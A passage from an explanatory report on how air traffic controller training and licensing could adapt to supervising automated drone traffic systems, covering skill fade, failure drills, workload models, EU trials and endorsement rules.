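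Refresher training covers standard procedures, emergencies and human factors, and from 2029 it must include an exam or a practical assessment. Conversion training prepares controllers for a change in their working environment, such as new equipment.

The minimum applies to hours at a position, whatever the controller does there. Suppose a controller directs 30 flights an hour, and automation later takes over 24 of them. In 100 hours, the controller would direct 600 flights instead of 3,000 but would still log 100 hours.

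### Where supervision would fit

The 2025 amendment mentions neither automation nor drones, but if an airport introduces a drone traffic system and its safety assessment identifies a need for training, controllers must complete a conversion course before they work with the system. The course content depends on the local assessment, so one airport might teach controllers what the software does when it can't find a route, while another might only teach them how to switch on a geofence.

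Schools could also cover supervision in initial training. The syllabus in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part ATCO* (2023) has relevant subjects on human factors, equipment and systems, and abnormal and emergency situations.

Testing how trainees handle software failures is harder to fit in. For a unit endorsement, an assessor has to watch the trainee at least once in live traffic under normal conditions, when the software will almost certainly work. If it fails once every 50 days, a full day of observation has a 2% chance of including a failure. The European Commission lets assessors supplement the live assessment with simulator sessions and interviews when a procedure does not come up, but does not require them to. A trainee could therefore qualify without an assessor seeing them deal with a software failure.

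### What a supervisor would have to learn

Barshi wants controllers to learn the logic behind their systems, so they can tell which state the automation should be in for a given traffic situation. He also recommends "proper paranoia", an awareness that even very reliable automation may do something unexpected at any moment. Both recommendations are expert advice rather than results of a training experiment.

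Five parts of today's training could change as follows for a tower controller who supervises drones. The suggested methods draw on the simulations by Janisch, de Rooij and others, and are not an official syllabus.

| Present competence or subject | Supervisory counterpart | How to teach it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and systems | Knowing the automation's limits | Show cases where the software finds no route or lacks a local rule | Stop a scenario and ask what the software will do next, and why |
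| Situational awareness | Monitoring drones that someone else directs | Practise finding the few drones that could affect crewed traffic | Blank the display and ask about those drones; count missed deviations |
| Separation and conflict resolution | Choosing when to intervene | Mix conflicts that the software resolves late with ones it misses | Count both missed and unnecessary interventions |
| Management of non-routine situations | Handling failures | Run unannounced failures, including some without an alarm | Measure the time to an effective action and the smallest distance between aircraft |
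| Traffic and capacity management | Setting airspace constraints instead of steering each drone | Handle the same traffic by closing airspace early and by steering drones | Count losses of separation, forgotten geofences and drone delays |

A single score would be misleading for some of these tests. Suppose a trainee sees 20 conflicts, of which the software resolves 16 and misses four. A trainee who never intervenes is right 80% of the time but misses every failure. One who always intervenes catches all four failures but also intervenes unnecessarily 16 times, which in a tower could create new conflicts.

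The test for the automation's limits should include situations the controller has never met at work. Experienced pilots in the Boeing 737 experiment had gaps in their knowledge that hundreds of hours of normal flying had not revealed.

### AUTOPACE's predictions

AUTOPACE, a research project in the EU's SESAR programme, tried to predict how high automation would affect controllers and what training they would need. Cañas, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Mental Workload in the Explanation of Automation Effects on ATC Performance*, define mental workload as a ratio:

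mental workload = demanded resources ÷ available resources

The demanded resources are the mental effort the tasks require for perception, comprehension, projection, decisions, and manual or spoken responses. The model adds a penalty when tasks interfere with each other, such as watching two displays at once. Controllers can reduce this interference by doing the most important task first.

The project's main assumption is that automation also changes the available resources. In an invented example, a software failure requires 12 units of effort. A controller with 15 units available has a workload of 0.8 (12/15) and can cope. If a long period of monitoring has reduced the available resources to 10, the same failure produces a workload of 1.2 (12/10), which is more than the controller can handle.

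Cañas and colleagues predict that controllers may drop out of the loop when workload is low, and then either miss a failure or react too late. They also predict that after one or more failures, controllers may become so agitated that they panic and act erratically. The project therefore looked for training that would help controllers stay involved during quiet periods and make good decisions under stress. Cañas and colleagues cite research on the importance of stress tolerance in controller training. A course on software alone would not develop that tolerance.

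They tested their hypotheses with a computer model of a controller, so the results are predictions about people rather than observations. The prediction about low workload fits the evidence on passive monitoring, but the one about panic has less support. The malfunctions in the Toulouse simulation did not significantly change expert ratings of the controllers' work, although that was a weak test.

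### Opening corridors without seeing the traffic

The FAA's *Research Plan to Investigate Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) Human Factors Implications* (2021) examines a job with even less direct control. It uses air taxis as its main example and follows the FAA's 2020 concept, in which they fly in corridors through controlled airspace. Controllers would decide which corridors are open, know which are in use, and respond when something goes wrong. They would not normally talk to aircraft in the corridors and would not see them on their radar displays.

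Controllers could not monitor individual air taxis, so they would need to practise choosing the right corridor settings and reacting quickly when an aircraft suddenly leaves a corridor. Controllers in de Rooij's study took longer to judge conflicts when more unfamiliar flights appeared, which suggests that these cases need practice.

The FAA lists training as an area for research, along with workload, stress, communication and teamwork, but does not propose a course or specific experiments. It recommends starting with inexpensive methods, such as task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller steps to find where errors could occur. Simulations with controllers would come later.

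Suppose an ambulance helicopter has to cross a corridor. The controller estimates when the helicopter will arrive, closes the corridor, checks that it is empty and clears the helicopter to cross. Writing down these steps reveals a weakness in the third, where the controller cannot see whether the corridor is empty and has to rely on a status message. Designers could fix the message before anyone builds a simulator, and trainers would know to teach controllers that a closed corridor may still have traffic in it.

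### Training needs in the PODIUM trials

The European project PODIUM tested early U-space services with real drones at five sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands. The trials took place in late 2018 and the first half of 2019, according to CORDIS's *Proving Operations of Drones with Initial UTM Management*. They comprised 73 flights in 18 scenarios.

EUROCONTROL used SESAR's human performance assessment process in these trials. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *EUROCONTROL's Renée Medwed-Pelchen presents the human performance work in PODIUM* describes its four areas:

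- Roles, responsibilities and working methods.
- The person and the technical system.
- Communication within the team.
- The transition to the new system, including job satisfaction, skills and training needs.

Training is sometimes the wrong remedy. Unmanned Airspace's *U-Space "technically feasible but concerns remain"* reports that the PODIUM project found a human supervisor had great difficulty responding adequately to unexpected events involving several drones. The project concluded that an automated supervisor function, working by fixed rules, was essential in such cases. Better training might speed up a supervisor's response to one drone, but the supervisor would still have to deal with several at once.

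PODIUM also called for standard phrases for drone crews and controllers to use with each other, and for procedures when a drone enters controlled airspace or has an emergency. It recommended setting aside areas where drones could wait or land. All of these have to exist before anyone can teach them, and without agreed procedures each instructor would have to invent their own.

These conclusions come from demonstrations and the participants' judgements. PODIUM recommended further trials with denser and more complex traffic. The process can identify training needs, but finding out whether a course has met them requires a later test.

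### What controllers said about their own training

Cindy Hendrikse, who previously worked in air traffic services in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers for a doctorate in law at the University of Cape Town. The respondents came from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (Hendrikse, 2025) combines the survey with a review of human factors research and a comparison of laws in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Africa. Hendrikse also reported the results in an August 2026 article on allAfrica.

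The article lists complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills among the survey's main findings. The University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025) also quotes Hendrikse describing excessive trust and loss of manual skill as survey findings. But the abstract of her thesis presents these problems as findings of the literature review. It reports different findings from the survey, namely that automation failures greatly increased workload and that controllers followed procedures whether or not the procedures were accurate.

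The survey was qualitative, and neither the abstract nor the article gives the number of respondents. It is evidence that some controllers see these problems, but it doesn't measure how common they are or how much skill controllers have lost. Measuring skill loss would require testing controllers, since they may not notice their own decline.

allAfrica reports that courses did not fully prepare controllers to work with automated systems, and that procedures written for older equipment did not suit the new systems. Most respondents used workarounds, such as manual interventions outside standard procedures, and Hendrikse links these to incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other. None of the respondents knew how their own operations already used AI, so they could not know its limits.

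Hendrikse also cites a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022 as a reason to ask whether automation had made flying safer. The rise is weak evidence about automation, because the previous year was during the pandemic and many light aircraft accidents do not involve controllers.

### Skill fade and Maastricht's quiet period

Skill fade is the loss of ability through lack of practice. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) is concerned that controllers may lose the ability to resolve conflicts by hand and make decisions under pressure, which they need when automation fails. Its *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) calls simulator training and manual exercises essential to preventing this, but gives no figures on how quickly these skills fade or how much practice would maintain them.

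The 90-day limit does not address this either, because it applies to controllers who are away from their position. Someone who supervises automation may work every day and still rarely resolve a conflict.

The pandemic created a similar situation without new automation. Traffic collapsed, and controllers at Maastricht had few aircraft to direct. Hendrickx notes that working at a position became boring and that the centre used "High Intensity Training" to maintain competency. A simulator can provide a busy sector, so controllers could practise conflicts they no longer met at work.

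Hendrickx presents no results, so the case shows that a large control centre took the risk seriously but leaves open whether the training worked. Even good results might not apply to supervisors. Maastricht's controllers had learned their skills in heavy traffic before the slump, while a future recruit might work with automation from the first day. The Maastricht controllers were also still directing the few remaining flights themselves, so they had less reason to become complacent.

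Hendrickx expects automation to give controllers more time for simulator training and also to let them handle more traffic. A provider that uses all the time saved to handle more flights will have none left for training.

### Practising a job that the software normally does

As automation improves, supervisors less often use the manual skills they will need when it fails. This problem is worst in en-route centres, where software could take over the same flights that controllers now direct. In a mixed tower, controllers still direct crewed aircraft every day, and they would move those aircraft if a drone went astray. But they would lack practice in noticing the stray drone, understanding the fault and moving an airliner in time.

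Simulator drills can provide this practice. Rules already require emergency training in refresher courses, so providers could add software failures without waiting for a new licence. The Wing study offers some indirect evidence that drills would help. Supervisors made fewer errors the second time the weather changed, but both runs took place on the same day, so the study does not show how long the benefit would last.

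Drills also need to be unpredictable. If every annual refresher day includes a software failure, controllers will look for one on that day and may relax for the rest of the year. Unannounced failures in ordinary simulator sessions would test monitoring better, especially if most sessions had no failures.

Another option is regular manual periods. For an hour each week, an en-route controller could direct all flights while the automation only monitors for conflicts. The controller would practise the whole job, including talking to real pilots. But for safety, a provider would probably choose quiet hours, when there are few difficult conflicts to practise on. De Rooij's flight-based allocation builds manual work into every shift, although no study has tested whether it preserves skill over months.

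If the drone software fails, the controller has to close airspace, protect crewed aircraft and get the drones' operators to land or hold them. The controller does not take over steering dozens of drones by hand, so a useful drill would cover shutting down the drone traffic and restarting it in stages.

Past outages show why the fallback needs its own plan. In August 2023, a flight plan containing two places with the same code shut down a British flight planning system. Staff had to process plans by hand, and the loss of capacity led to about 2,000 cancellations. A year later, Brașov Airport in Romania stopped operations overnight when its remote tower lost the video feed. IFATCA uses both cases to argue for trained controllers and contingency plans. But both failures were obvious, so they provide little evidence about whether training would help controllers notice when software silently fails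 to reroute a drone.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping manual skills. In one of the experiments by Griffiths and colleagues, people with better manual skills also coped better with automation failures. Failure drills, manual periods and high-intensity training are all reasonable recommendations, but they have less support. The research described here has not compared them or established how often supervisors need them.

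### Separate ratings and system-based licences

Some organisations want to change to a system-based licence, under which controllers would qualify on a particular traffic management system. The system would supply much of the local knowledge about geography, procedures and traffic patterns, so controllers could move between sectors or units more easily. This might ease staff shortages.

IFATCA opposes licences based solely on the equipment or automation in use. It argues that such licences undervalue the skills and knowledge controllers need in situations the system cannot handle. In 2025, its committees proposed making its provisional policy on this permanent. IFATCA represents controllers and so has an interest in how their qualifications are defined, but the missing rule for Amsterdam arrivals in de Rooij's final experiment supports its point about local knowledge.

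Controller licensing already depends partly on equipment. Under EASA's definition, the surveillance rating for en-route control certifies that the holder can provide the service with surveillance equipment. A separate endorsement for supervising drone traffic would therefore not be a radical change, provided it added to a controller's existing qualifications instead of replacing them.

Separate endorsements for directing crewed traffic and managing drone airspace would also help ensure that controllers practise both. The European Commission requires minimum hours for each unit endorsement, so a controller who wanted to keep both endorsements would have to spend enough time on each job. If the provider gave one endorsement for the combined position, the controller could meet the minimum while doing very little of one job.

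The disadvantage is more complicated staffing, since a small tower might not have enough qualified people for every shift. Employers are already looking for more flexibility in remote tower centres, where controllers work for several airports. *Using flexible controller validation methods to advance the endorsement practices* (2025) surveyed 38 European controllers about more flexible endorsements for such centres. They raised some safety concerns, but the survey recorded their expectations and did not measure their performance.

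A dedicated drone airspace manager could have a narrower qualification. This would suit the manager Janisch proposes, who would mostly use the passive strategy. But a manager without a controller's licence could not take over the crewed traffic if the tower became overloaded. Someone new to the approach area would also need more than the few days' training suggested in the North Sea trial.

Employers still want people with a controller's judgement. Kathirvelu Krishnan, who heads controller training at Singapore's aviation authority, told The Straits Times that even sophisticated tools need a well-trained officer to make the decisions. CANSO (2025) argues that providers should manage training, recruitment, equipment design and incident investigation together, because automation and new airspace users are changing the work. For a drone traffic display, this would mean involving trainers while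 designers can still change it. If a controller needs a long course to remember which circling drones will move when a geofence goes off, a clearer label may be the better investment.
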